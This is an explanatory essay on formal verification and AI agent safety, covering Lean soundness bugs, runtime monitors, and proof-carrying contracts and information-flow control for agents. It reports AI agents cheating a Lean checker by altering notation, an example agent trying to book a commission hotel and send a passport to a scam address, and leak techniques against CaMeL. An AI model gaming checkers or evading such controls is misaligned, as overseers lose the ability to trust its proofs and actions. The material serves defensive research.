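Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, took this to show that rechecking with an independent program had not been enough. But the Lean developers concluded that independent checking still works, because the forgery needed two different bugs at once. They seem right that a second checker makes forgery much harder. However, multiplying the two checkers' failure rates would understate the risk, because a forger can keep looking for a proof that passes both. The second checker must also be designed independently.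 A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the kernel because its developers had copied the design of the flawed part.

Six days before fixing the July flaw, the developers had fixed another, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* explains that Hulin's bug did not affect comparator. The reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists five definite soundness bugs, including these two, and two of the five affected comparator. Its *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* highlights three soundness issues that adversarial testing with AI had uncovered. So kernel bugs are less rare than they looked in 2025, at least when capable models are used to look for them.

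While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the security company Trail of Bits found a separate problem in Lean's compiler and library rather than its kernel. A Lean proof can run compiled code and accept the answer as a fact, which is fast but requires trusting the compiler too. For one text-handling function, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers. On 9 September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a very short "proof" of the theorem that relied on this mismatch.

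All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the mismatch. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the more dangerous part about 90 minutes after the report, and the team merged it within about three hours. Another contributor repaired the rest after five days. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc1 (2026-08-10)* describes the first pre-release version to include the patch, a month before the public account. An auditor can tell when a proof has relied on compiled code in this way, even without knowing about any particular bug, because Lean can list the axioms a theorem rests on, and the list will have an extra entry.

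The developers have also made it easier to compare checkers. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean's proof checkers, had 36 entries, some variants of one another, and 97 invalid proofs. The official checker, version 4.35.0, rejected all 97, while several others accepted at least one. This result is reassuring about known tricks but is weaker evidence about undiscovered ones.

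Certificates should therefore state which checker and version accepted the proof. If that version had a flaw, the remedy is usually to recheck the proof with a repaired version, as Brossard recommends. This takes only hours, even for Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) recorded the July flaw on 20 August as CVE-2026-72844, which auditors can search for in security databases.

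### How far to trust the proved parts

Except for the forged proofs, the theorems held in all of these cases. CompCert's optimising stages, the three distributed protocols, the secrecy of the Wi-Fi key and the verified part of lean-zip all survived determined attempts to break them. Fonseca and colleagues offer a plausible reason. One mistake is enough to make ordinary code fail, but verified code fails to do what was proved only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides the first.

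The sample is small and consists mostly of research projects. Fonseca and colleagues also note that they concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs deeper in the trusted base. Failures at the edges are still serious, since a Verdi user could lose data in a crash even though the protocol was correct.

An auditor should therefore start with the code that connects the proved part to everything else, and with the conditions that one proof assumes and another must establish. If whoever supplied the proof might gain from cheating, the auditor should check the proof checker and its version first.

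## Checking that the physical world matches the model

The proof about the server room's cooling assumed a disturbance of at most 0.5 degrees in a minute. If a door jams open and the real disturbance reaches 0.8 degrees, the highest possible temperature rises from 25 °C to 10 × (2 + 0.8) = 28 °C, above the 26 °C limit. The proof is still valid, so a proof checker would accept it again.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of renaming the file for a verified bouncing-ball model from `bouncing-ball.kyx` to `car.kyx`. The proof still succeeds, but it doesn't make any car safer.

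### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The people assessing the alarm doubted it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the software was correct would not have prevented this. Such a proof shows that any system obeying the program also meets the specification. But people write both the program and the specification in terms of the same model, so the program can meet the specification perfectly even if the model leaves out the moon. Smith would rather call the result "relative consistency" than correctness.

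Smith thinks the problem is permanent, because a model has to leave things out to be usable, but an action takes place in the whole world. For example, traffic lights that rely on metal detectors often fail to respond to bicycles, which contain too little metal. Logicians have a precise theory of how a description relates to a model, but Smith says nobody has one for how a model relates to the world. Simulation doesn't help, because a simulator is also built from a model. Only experience in the real setting helps, and Smith hoped nobody would ever get that experience with a nuclear defence system.

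The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that an algorithm is an abstract object that people can prove things about, whereas a program running on a machine is a physical cause. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing what programs do is "not even a theoretical possibility".

In a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, ten researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that he had cited nobody who claimed to offer absolute guarantees. Fetzer replied that he was attacking the position of Tony Hoare, a founder of the field. Hoare had written that people can in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text, by deduction alone.

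The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute later that year in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. A reader then pointed out that his quotation from Hoare left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that the missing words didn't settle the dispute, because an environment can be either the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

Barwise himself thought that program verification is applied mathematics, and that its conclusions are only as good as the fit between the model and the thing modelled. The fit is unusually good for computers but much worse for their surroundings, especially the people who use them. He thought modelling the solar system was "a piece of cake" by comparison.

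Little dispute remains about whether the gap exists. Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". Smith said nearly the same thing in 1985. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, still rejects Fetzer's conclusion, arguing that it only works against someone who wants to abandon testing. The developers of seL4 do test their verified kernel, for example to measure its speed and to confirm that its system calls do what people intended.

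### Testing the model while the system runs

Nobody can prove in advance that the door won't jam, but a thermometer can reveal it when it happens. Rearranging the equation for the room gives the disturbance from two readings a minute apart:

*w* = *T*′ − 0.9*T* − 2

If the result is between −0.5 and 0.5, the room's behavior fits the model, and the proof applies to that minute. Otherwise, the controller can switch to a fallback, such as running the cooling at full power.

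Suppose the room is at 20 °C when the door jams and the disturbance stays at 0.8. The table compares this check with two simpler ones.

| What the controller checks | When the check first fails | Temperature by then (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| The disturbance is within 0.5 | After 1 minute | 20.8 |
| The temperature is at most 25, as proved | After 10 minutes | 25.2 |
| The temperature is at most 26, as specified | After 14 minutes | 26.2 |

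Checking the model against the physical world gives 13 minutes' more warning than checking the specification directly, because by the time the specification fails, the damage has already happened.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, present a method for deriving such checks from the model automatically, with a proof that the checks are right. Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller sets the flow to between −1 and 1 litre per second, and it acts at least once every *ε* seconds. If the tank can hold *m* litres and now holds *x*, the rule is

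flow ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*ε*

The controller limits the flow into the tank so that the tank cannot overflow before the controller next acts. If the tank can hold 100 litres, now holds 95 and the controller acts every 10 seconds, the flow may be at most 0.5 litres per second. With this rule, a theorem prover can show that the tank never overflows, however long the system runs.

ModelPlex produces three programs, called monitors, that run alongside the real system:

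- The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves. The real controller can be complicated and unverified. If it asks for a flow of 0.8, which could take the tank to 103 litres, the monitor replaces the command with one that is safe in the model.
- The model monitor compares the latest readings with the previous ones. If the tank held 80 litres and the flow was 0.5, it should hold 85 ten seconds later. If the sensor reads 88, perhaps because a valve is leaking, the monitor starts the fallback.
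- The prediction monitor checks whether the tank would stay safe until the next reading even if the water departed from the model by a stated amount.

The model monitor checks whether any run of the model leads from the last set of readings to the current one. Doing this directly would require solving differential equations while the tank fills, so the prover reduces the condition to simple arithmetic beforehand. For the tank, the monitor checks that the flow obeyed the rule, the new level equals the old level plus flow times time, neither level is negative, and no more than *ε* seconds have passed.

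Writing these conditions by hand is risky. For example, the model resets a timer at the start of each cycle, so a programmer might require the timer to read zero. That condition would almost always fail because the timer has been running since the reset.

The resulting argument combines a proof that covers every run of the model with a monitor that confirms the present run is one of them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes the same combination for a safety model for self-driving cars, where real driving cannot be assumed to match the model.

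### Errors in the readings

Real sensors and valves are never exact, so monitors built from an idealised model would keep triggering the fallback. Mitsch and Platzer deal with this by putting the expected errors into the model before proving anything. Suppose the level sensor can be wrong by 1 litre, the real inflow can be 10% higher than the setting, and the controller's clock can run 5% slow. The permitted flow in the example then falls from 0.5 to

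(100 − 95 − 1) × 0.95/(1.1 × 10) ≈ 0.35 litres per second

The tank fills more slowly, which is the cost of a proof that allows for the equipment people actually have.

Sometimes the sensors aren't accurate enough for this check. The server room stays within its limit as long as the disturbance never exceeds 0.6, so an ideal monitor would react to everything above 0.6 and nothing below 0.5. If each thermometer reading can be wrong by up to *e* degrees, the calculated disturbance can be wrong by up to *e* + 0.9*e* = 1.9*e* in either direction. The monitor can separate 0.5 from 0.6 only if 2 × 1.9*e* is at most 0.1, which requires a thermometer accurate to about 0.026 degrees. With a less accurate one, the operator has to accept either false alarms or missed ones. Comparing readings taken further apart in time would help, but it would also delay the alarm.

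### What a monitor can miss

A model monitor detects a problem only after it has begun. If a disturbance of 2 °C occurs in a room at 25 °C, the temperature reaches 26.5 °C before the next reading.

The prediction monitor is meant for this case. If no disturbance can ever exceed 2, the controller should start the fallback whenever the room is above about 24.4 °C, because 0.9 × 24.4 + 2 + 2 is almost 26. But somebody has to supply the figure of 2, and Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model. Monitoring therefore replaces the assumption that the disturbance never exceeds 0.5 with the assumption that it never exceeds 2, which is much easier to defend.

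The fallback has assumptions of its own. Closing the inlet valve saves the tank only if the valve isn't the part that has failed.

A faulty sensor can also hide the problem completely. Suppose the thermometer gets stuck at 20 °C. Both readings are then 20, so the calculated disturbance is 20 − 18 − 2 = 0, and the room seems to match the model while the servers overheat. The same happens if the thermometer gets stuck anywhere between 15 and 25 °C. A second thermometer would expose the fault, provided it doesn't fail in the same way.

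Other quantities may have no sensor. The model gives the room a single temperature, so a hot corner behind the racks appears in neither the proof nor the readings. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that sensors reveal only in part, but someone still has to anticipate the hot corner and add it to the model.

### Comparing a collision-avoidance system with a proof

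Engineers can also use a proof to look for problems before a system goes into service. In the 2010s the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft gets too close. It is meant to prevent near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

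The core of ACAS X is a huge table of scores. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft as sequences of random steps and had a computer find the advice with the best average result. They set a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for each alert, because pilots won't accept a system that interrupts them constantly. Other researchers tested the system on large numbers of simulated encounters, some based on recorded flights.

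In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) started from the physics instead. For each piece of advice, they proved which positions and speeds make it safe, meaning that no near-collision can follow if the pilot complies. The proof covers every way of complying, including climbing faster than asked. It assumes the other aircraft keeps a constant velocity and the pilot responds within a set time and with at least a set acceleration.

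They then compared these safe regions with version 13 of the table, which has scores for 648 billion situations. The comparison took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers. They counted a conflict whenever the table's advice failed the proved condition but some other advice would have met it.

The first comparison covered the 196 billion situations in which no alert was already active, and there were conflicts in about 15 billion of them, nearly 8%. In one conflict, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. Another is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the two are closing at 200 feet per second, so they will pass in 20 seconds. If nobody does anything, the first aircraft will climb 660 feet in that time and the second will descend 500, so they will pass about 560 feet apart. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the first pilot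 follows it by leveling off at once, the aircraft will climb only about 70 feet, and the two will pass about 30 feet apart.

However, ACAS X can change its advice a few seconds later. The full system resolved many of Jeannin and colleagues' conflicts this way when they were used as test cases. The researchers therefore proved a weaker condition, under which the first piece of advice is acceptable if a later one can still prevent the near-collision. Far fewer conflicts remained, and the number depended heavily on what the model assumed about the pilot. The table shows four of the 16 combinations they tried, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

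| Pilot's delay before following the first and the corrected advice | Largest acceleration before following advice | Conflicts | Situations with no provably safe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 seconds | Almost none | 266 million | 11.0 billion |
| 0 and 1 seconds | *g*/2 | 399 million | 11.0 billion |
| 5 and 7 seconds | Almost none | 32 million | 11.6 billion |
| 5 and 7 seconds | *g*/2 | 899 million | 14.2 billion |

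A slow but steady pilot produces the fewest conflicts, because a conflict can occur only when better advice exists, and with a slow pilot there is often none. The number of conflicts is therefore a poor measure of danger, but the conflicts themselves give designers a good list of places where the table could be improved.

Jeannin and colleagues turned some of the remaining conflicts into short test encounters and shared them with the ACAS X designers. The designers had already found the "do not climb" behaviour in their own simulations and were correcting it in a later version. The proof added a way to search the whole table for similar problems, including cases that no later advice could rescue.

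A conflict doesn't always mean the table is wrong. The proved conditions are sometimes stricter than necessary, and they allow for the worst a pilot might do, while the table's designers optimised for the average. A situation without a conflict may still be unsafe in the air, because the comparison assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and checked only the situations listed in the table, although the real system also interpolates between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as a thorough test, not a verification.

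### Proofs about AI in the physical world

Aircraft are relatively easy to model because their motion follows simple equations and a pilot can be reduced to a delay and a range of accelerations. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed the far more ambitious goal of controlling even highly capable AI by building only systems that provably meet requirements set by people. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a framework for this called guaranteed safe AI. It needs a mathematical model of how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, according to the model. The British research agency ARIA set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to pursue the idea.

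Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that such proofs can't give strong guarantees about the physical world. One of his reasons is that a prediction needs accurate initial conditions. In the server room the only initial condition is a temperature between 18 and 22 °C, but nobody can measure the full state of a human body, let alone a city. Another is that people and biology are too complicated to model well enough. To prove that a newly designed molecule harms nobody, for example, a prover would need a far more complete model of the body than any biologists have.

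A proof can cover whole ranges of conditions, as the server-room proof does, so it doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, a guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm. If the model turns out to be wrong during use, a monitor and a fallback can limit the consequences.

This works well for some systems, but wider ranges make safety harder to prove. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for slower and more erratic pilots, the number of situations with no provably safe advice rose from 11.0 billion to 14.2 billion. For human biology, ranges wide enough to be realistic would probably leave almost no action that anyone could certify.

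The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow jobs such as running a cooling system, where engineers can measure the important quantities, justify a bound on the disturbances and build a fallback that works in time. Dickson's objections are much harder to answer when the specification is that an AI harms nobody.

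## Requiring an AI agent to justify each action

An AI agent uses tools to do things like book hotels or send email. Tools are programs that run on the agent's behalf with inputs it chooses. The agent's request to run a tool, known as a tool call, does nothing until another program carries it out. That program can first require evidence that the call is acceptable. The evidence may be a proof that the call stays within agreed limits, or a record showing that no untrusted or secret data influenced it.

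### Letting the untrusted side write the proof

The computer scientist George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in 1997. The supplier of an untrusted program attaches a proof that the program meets your safety policy, and your computer checks the proof before running the program. Necula first used this method to show that a program accesses only the memory assigned to it, according to *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026).

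The stranger who supplies the program also has to find the proof, which is harder than checking it. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) notes that you don't have to trust the stranger or the compiler, because an unsafe program has no valid proof of safety. For a simple policy, the proof can consist of just notes in the program giving the type of each piece of data, such as "whole number" or "text".

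You still have to trust the proof checker, and the proofs can become unmanageable. *Keel* (2026) mentions ExoBPF, a project that used proof-carrying code for small programs loaded into an operating system's kernel. Its proofs were very large, and the project ended. Keel uses proofs more modestly, to get safe programs accepted when the kernel's usual analysis rejects them.

### Booking a trip for at most 2,000 euros

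Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require an AI agent to supply a proof with every tool call. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, and the agency has interests of its own. The two sides sign a contract with three limits:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
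- The passport may go only to the consulate.
- Every hotel it books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

A program called the Airlock enforces the contract. It runs the agent in a sandbox, where the agent can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools. It also holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee. An AI model rates the hotels using a prompt that both sides agreed on when they signed.

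Each tool comes with a model that lists every state a call might lead to. The list includes states reached halfway through the call and changes that other people might make in the meantime. For a booking of up to *q* euros, for example, the recorded total either stays the same or rises by *q*. A call then goes through five steps:

1. The agent chooses a tool and an input, such as a night at Hotel Aurora for up to 900 euros.
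2. The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove about this call, which is called the obligation.
3. The agent, or another program helping it, writes a proof in Lean.
4. A proof checker examines the proof.
5. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out exactly that call. Otherwise it does nothing and sends back the reason.

To write the obligation, the Airlock considers every state that satisfies the contract and fits what the agent can see. From each of these, the model must allow at least one state during the call, and every state it allows must satisfy the contract. For the budget, this comes down to

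*committed* + *q* ≤ 2,000

Suppose an agent must prove that a booking will keep total spending within 2,000 euros. With 900 euros already committed, it can prove this for a booking of up to 1,100 euros. If it knew only that the committed total was between 900 and 1,000 euros, it would have to assume 1,000 and could book for at most another 1,000.

The model has to allow at least one state because "every state it allows satisfies the contract" is trivially true if it allows none. This requirement also lets the contract set conditions for using a tool. The model for collecting the fee allows no states until the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, so the agent can't prove the obligation before then.

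The paper illustrates this with a session in which the agent is not entirely honest:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Refused, because the hotel has no rating |
| Rate Hotel Belvedere, then rate it again | 5 both times, because the Airlock keeps the first answer |
| Rate Hotel Aurora | 8 |
| Book Hotel Aurora for up to 900 euros | Allowed |
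| Send the passport to an address given in an email | Refused, because the address is not the consulate's |
| Collect the fee while the visa is pending | Refused |
| Collect the fee after all bookings and the visa | Allowed |

The Airlock rejects the calls because their obligations are false. It does so without any information about the commission and without identifying the email as a scam. The agent also never receives the contents of the passport, so it can't include the passport number in a message to a hotel.

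The Airlock writes the obligation itself, which matters because an agent might otherwise make it trivial to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues report that AI agents have cheated a Lean submission system by changing its notation so that the statement they had to prove became trivial.

### Fewer refusals than a fixed rule

A simpler guard could limit each night to 600 euros, which would keep three nights within the budget at 1,800 euros or less. But it would also block a trip with one night at 900 euros and two at 500, even though the total of 1,900 is within the budget. The contract allows the agent to book all three of those nights.

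Ciliberto and colleagues prove that if a rule uses the same models and the same view of the current state, and never allows a call that could break the contract, it allows only calls whose obligations are true. For some contracts, no program can decide which obligations are true, so every automatic rule must refuse some safe calls. The Airlock avoids this limit because it only checks proofs, but the agent may fail to find a proof that exists.

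In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that a proof written by an AI model may not match the action the system carries out. They have a solver derive the check from the action itself. In a test with money transfers, no attack succeeded, and the solver blocked no legitimate transfers and took 0.44 milliseconds on average. The tests were small, and the method works only for limits simple enough for a solver to decide. The Airlock deals with the same objection by running only the tool and input named in the obligation it has checked.

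The budget doesn't require the agent to make progress. The agent could spend 1,900 euros on the first night, which would satisfy the contract but probably make it impossible to complete the trip.

### What has to be true outside the proof

By the main theorem about the world, if seven conditions are met, the protection that the two sides specified holds at every moment from when the contract starts until it closes. It holds whatever calls the agent requests and whatever proofs it submits.

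| Condition | Meaning | Example in the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only true statements | The agent can't exploit a flaw in Lean like those found in 2026 |
| Coverage | The models include every state that a call can really lead to | A booking never adds more than *q* to the recorded total |
| Control | The Airlock starts the contract within its limits and keeps it there between calls | It ends the contract and refunds the fee before the 30-day deadline |
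| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs only calls that it has checked | Nobody changes the hotel or the price after the check |
| Fidelity | The recorded state stays a true description of the world | The record covers every payment that the hotel can collect |
| Adequacy | Keeping the record within the limits gives people the specified protection | If the recorded total is at most 2,000 euros, so is actual spending |
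| Isolation | The agent affects the world only through calls that the Airlock runs | The agent has no access to the payment account |

Control is necessary because the world changes while the agent is thinking. Take an agent that runs computing jobs on a budget of 100 euros. The jobs cost 2 euros a minute and take up to 3 minutes to shut down, and the Airlock checks the bill every 5 minutes. It can safely wait for the next check only if

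*bill* + 2 × (5 + 3) ≤ 100

Once the bill passes 84 euros, the Airlock must stop the jobs even though some money is left. Proofs also take time, so the agent must show that its call will still be safe after a stated number of these checks.

Fidelity depends on recording payments in the right order. Suppose the agent has booked rooms for 1,900 euros, but receipts for only 900 have arrived. If the record counted receipts, the agent could prove that it had room for another 1,000 euros. The Airlock therefore records the maximum amount of each payment before it sends the instruction, and never removes the entry. As long as the payment provider doesn't charge more than each maximum,

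*charged* ≤ *recorded* ≤ 2,000

and adequacy follows by arithmetic.

Bookings are harder to record usefully. A record that the hotel confirmed a room remains true even if the hotel later cancels, but the family wants a room that the hotel is still holding. A record that the room is still being held is accurate only if the hotel keeps its promise. A digital signature can prove that the confirmation came from the hotel, but not that the hotel will honour it.

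Adequacy can also fail because people forget to ask for something. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. Their own travel contract may have a similar gap. If the consulate refuses the visa, the Airlock refunds the 300-euro fee, but nothing in the contract's summary requires the hotels to refund up to 2,000 euros of bookings.

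### Where noninterference comes in

Coverage and fidelity have to hold for any agent, including a malicious one. Nobody can examine every possible agent, so Ciliberto and colleagues examine each tool as if no agent were running beside it. Isolation justifies this. While a call is running, nothing the agent does changes the world, the record or the running tool, and every other process affects these three in the same way whether or not the agent is there. Removing the agent's steps therefore does not change what the call can do. This is a noninterference argument, much like Rushby's proof by single steps.

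The property would fail if the agent also had the family's card number. It could pay for something while an approved call was running, and the record would no longer match the world. The Airlock could account for such payments in its models, but it would then have to refuse nearly every call, because the agent might exceed the budget during any of them.

This form of noninterference applies only to what the agent does outside its approved calls. The calls themselves are supposed to have effects.

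Ciliberto and colleagues have published a Lean version of their definitions and proofs, but it can't confirm that the payment provider respects its limits, that the hotel keeps the room or that the sandbox has no vulnerabilities. They propose listing every such assumption, along with the evidence for it and who is responsible if it fails. They haven't yet tested whether people can write contracts that match their intentions, or whether agents can find proofs in time and at an acceptable cost. The theory also covers only one agent under one contract.

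### Using types in place of proofs

A type checker can sometimes do the same job with much less work. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes a program in Haskell, whose types show what effects a program can have. If the program doesn't have the required type, it never runs, and the agent gets the error message and tries again.

One of their examples, a library that lets an agent open files only through tokens, would suit the clean-up script. The agent receives a token for a folder. When it asks for a file in that folder, the library follows all links and refuses if they lead outside the folder. An agent with a token for `/srv/app/build` couldn't empty the shared folder through a link, unless somebody changed the link between the check and the deletion.

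Types are less suited to limits that require reasoning about a particular call. In another example, the agent can add entries to a list of publications only if they come from a trusted database. The type guarantees where each entry came from, but the agent could still add papers on the wrong subject.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

The fake visa email is a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in data that an agent will read. The Airlock stops it because the address breaks a limit, but would not stop an email from persuading the agent to choose a worse hotel within the budget. Information-flow control addresses how such data influences the agent's choices.

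*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes Fides, a system that puts two labels on all data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Cara may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

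These labels are very restrictive for an ordinary agent. Once it reads an untrusted email, everything in its conversation counts as untrusted, and a policy against acting on untrusted data will stop it from sending anything. Fides avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the main AI model only the variable's name. Suppose the user asks for a summary of recent emails to be sent to a manager:

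1. The main model decides to fetch the emails, and Fides stores them in a variable.
2. The main model asks a second model to summarise the variable. The second model can read the emails but has no tools.
3. Fides stores the summary, which is also untrusted, in another variable.
4. The main model asks the email tool to send that variable to the manager, and Fides checks the labels against the policy.

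A malicious email can corrupt the summary, but it can't determine the recipient or trigger a second message, because the model that makes those decisions never receives the email as input.

Some tasks don't allow this separation. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the agent has to read the list to know what to do. If other people can add to the list, a policy that keeps untrusted text from choosing actions has to block the task.

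Fides has a noninterference theorem for integrity, which means that untrusted data can't influence protected decisions. Its guarantee for secrecy, called explicit secrecy, is weaker because it covers the copying of secret data but not leaks through branches that depend on that data. An agent could still reveal that a bank balance is above a million euros by sending the message "hello" only in that case. Costa and colleagues consider their guarantees sufficient to stop most practical injection attacks.

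They tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack. With these policies in force, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used the model GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. With the policies switched off, Fides completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent and some attacks succeeded, so the variables alone don't provide the security. (Both models are now well behind the best ones, so these task figures may no longer be typical.)

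### A language in which every value has a label

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that Fides' theorem applies to only one design of agent. They also found leaks in CaMeL, a related system in which the main model writes a program to carry out the user's request. One was the branch leak described earlier, which CaMeL misses when the program skips the assignment.

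The other leak came from CaMeL's retries. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on one bit of a secret. CaMeL's label tracking didn't cover the loop that starts each new attempt, so an attacker could learn a different bit from each attempt and recover a 256-bit key in 256 attempts.

Garby and colleagues therefore designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for writing agents. Every value and every conversation with an AI model has a label. Code that the model writes runs with the label of the conversation that produced it. A program can copy a conversation, let the copy read an untrusted email and then discard the copy, so programmers can themselves build the separation used in Fides.

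Their theorem covers every program in the language. For two runs that differ only in data an observer may not see, it compares the probabilities of what the observer sees, because AI models' answers vary randomly. Ideally these probabilities would be equal, but the theorem allows them to differ because it ignores whether a program finishes, and a run that the policy stops counts as unfinished. The table shows one such difference.

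| Outcome | Secret is 0 | Secret is 1 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| "No" | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| No answer | 20% | 10% | |

The theorem permits a difference if the larger probabilities for the finished runs add up to at most 100%, as they do here. The unfinished runs could then have finished in a way that made the two columns identical. In this example, the missing 20% would all be "no" and the missing 10% would all be "yes". If a program always finishes, the probabilities must be equal. Otherwise, the statistical distance between the two sets of answers is at most the average chance of no answer, which is 15% here.

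A program that always answers when the secret is 0 and never answers when it is 1 also satisfies the theorem, although anyone who waits long enough can guess the secret. This weakness results from how the language prevents leaks through branches. It stops a run that is about to change a public conversation inside a secret branch, and the stop can reveal something. Leaking one bit per run is often acceptable, but if an operator automatically restarted stopped agents from outside the language, CaMeL's second leak could return.

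Programmers sometimes need to treat untrusted data as trusted, for example after a user has confirmed an account number found in an invoice. The language has an explicit command for this, so a reviewer can find every exception. Garby and colleagues prove that such an integrity exception doesn't weaken the secrecy guarantee. Their Lean proofs are about the same program that runs the agents and calls the AI model.

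On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks, and turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. The theorem guarantees that labels follow the data, but the programmer decides what each label permits, so the two successful attacks don't contradict it.

### What a permitted action has shown

| Evidence | What it establishes | What could still go wrong on the trip |
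|---|---|---|
| A proof under a contract | The call keeps the stated limits, if the conditions hold | A hotel's email persuades the agent to book a worse room that is rated 7 |
| An integrity label | Untrusted data did not influence the protected decision | The agent misreads the family's request and books the wrong week |
| A confidentiality label | The call doesn't send secret data to people who may not read it | The agent books three hotels for the same night |

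The two methods complement each other. A contract can limit the damage from an agent's own mistakes, which labels don't address, and labels can stop manipulation that stays within the contract's limits.

Neither method shows that an action has no effect. A permitted booking commits the family to paying 900 euros, and it may take the last room from somebody else. A contract could forbid the clean-up script from writing outside the build folder, but it couldn't directly require the files to end up as they would have without the script, because a contract limits one course of events at a time and this requirement compares two.

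### Blocked tasks, broad labels and long contracts

Labels on private data tend to spread to anything that might contain that data. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, which protects a user's private data without trusting the AI model or even the user's prompt. Once an agent has sent a passport number to an airline, GAAP labels everything the airline sends back as possibly containing the number, even a confirmation that doesn't mention the passport. If the agent then tries to email the confirmation to a friend, GAAP asks the user whether the friend may have the passport number.

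GAAP stores each answer so the user doesn't have to repeat it. It also lets the agent specify in its first plan which results the model will see later, which slows the spread of labels. In tests, GAAP blocked every attempt to disclose private data and lowered the task completion rate by up to 10%. It doesn't guarantee integrity, so an injected instruction could still make the agent buy the wrong thing, as long as the purchase disclosed only what the user had allowed.

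With contracts, most of the work comes before the agent starts. Somebody has to write the limits, model every tool and find out what the outside services guarantee. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that much of this work can be reused. A payment tool could come with a model and proofs that work for many contracts with different budgets. Combining it with a booking tool would still require checking that neither tool affects the other in ways their models leave out.

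They also suggest using AI to draft contracts, explain them in plain language and look for absurd results the limits would permit, such as a hotel in the week after the flight home. The family could then correct the contract before signing it. That seems a good use of AI, although a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the contract is complete.

Finding the proofs may be the smaller problem, because most obligations in the travel contract are simple arithmetic or a check against a short list, which Lean can often prove automatically. Harder limits could require very large proofs, which were a problem for ExoBPF. Even a correct proof is useless if it arrives after the permitted number of checks, and the agent then has to start again from the current state or choose another action.

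## Judging a certificate that an agent writes for itself

The Airlock can accept proofs from the agent it restrains because it has them checked. Other certificates depend much more on who produced them.

### Rechecking a proof and rerunning a simulation

Suppose an agent submits the clean-up script with two certificates. One is a proof that no file outside the build folder changes. The other is a report of 1,000 rollouts in which no such file changed.

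The reviewer can run the proof through their own checker. If it passes, the theorem holds in the model, whoever wrote the proof. The reviewer still has to make sure it is the right theorem. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own code while trying to prove theorems in Lean. A program that the agents can't change rechecks every proof before it counts. It rejects proofs that contain `sorry` or `admit`, Lean's placeholders for missing steps. It also rejects commands that would let an agent prove an unrelated theorem instead.

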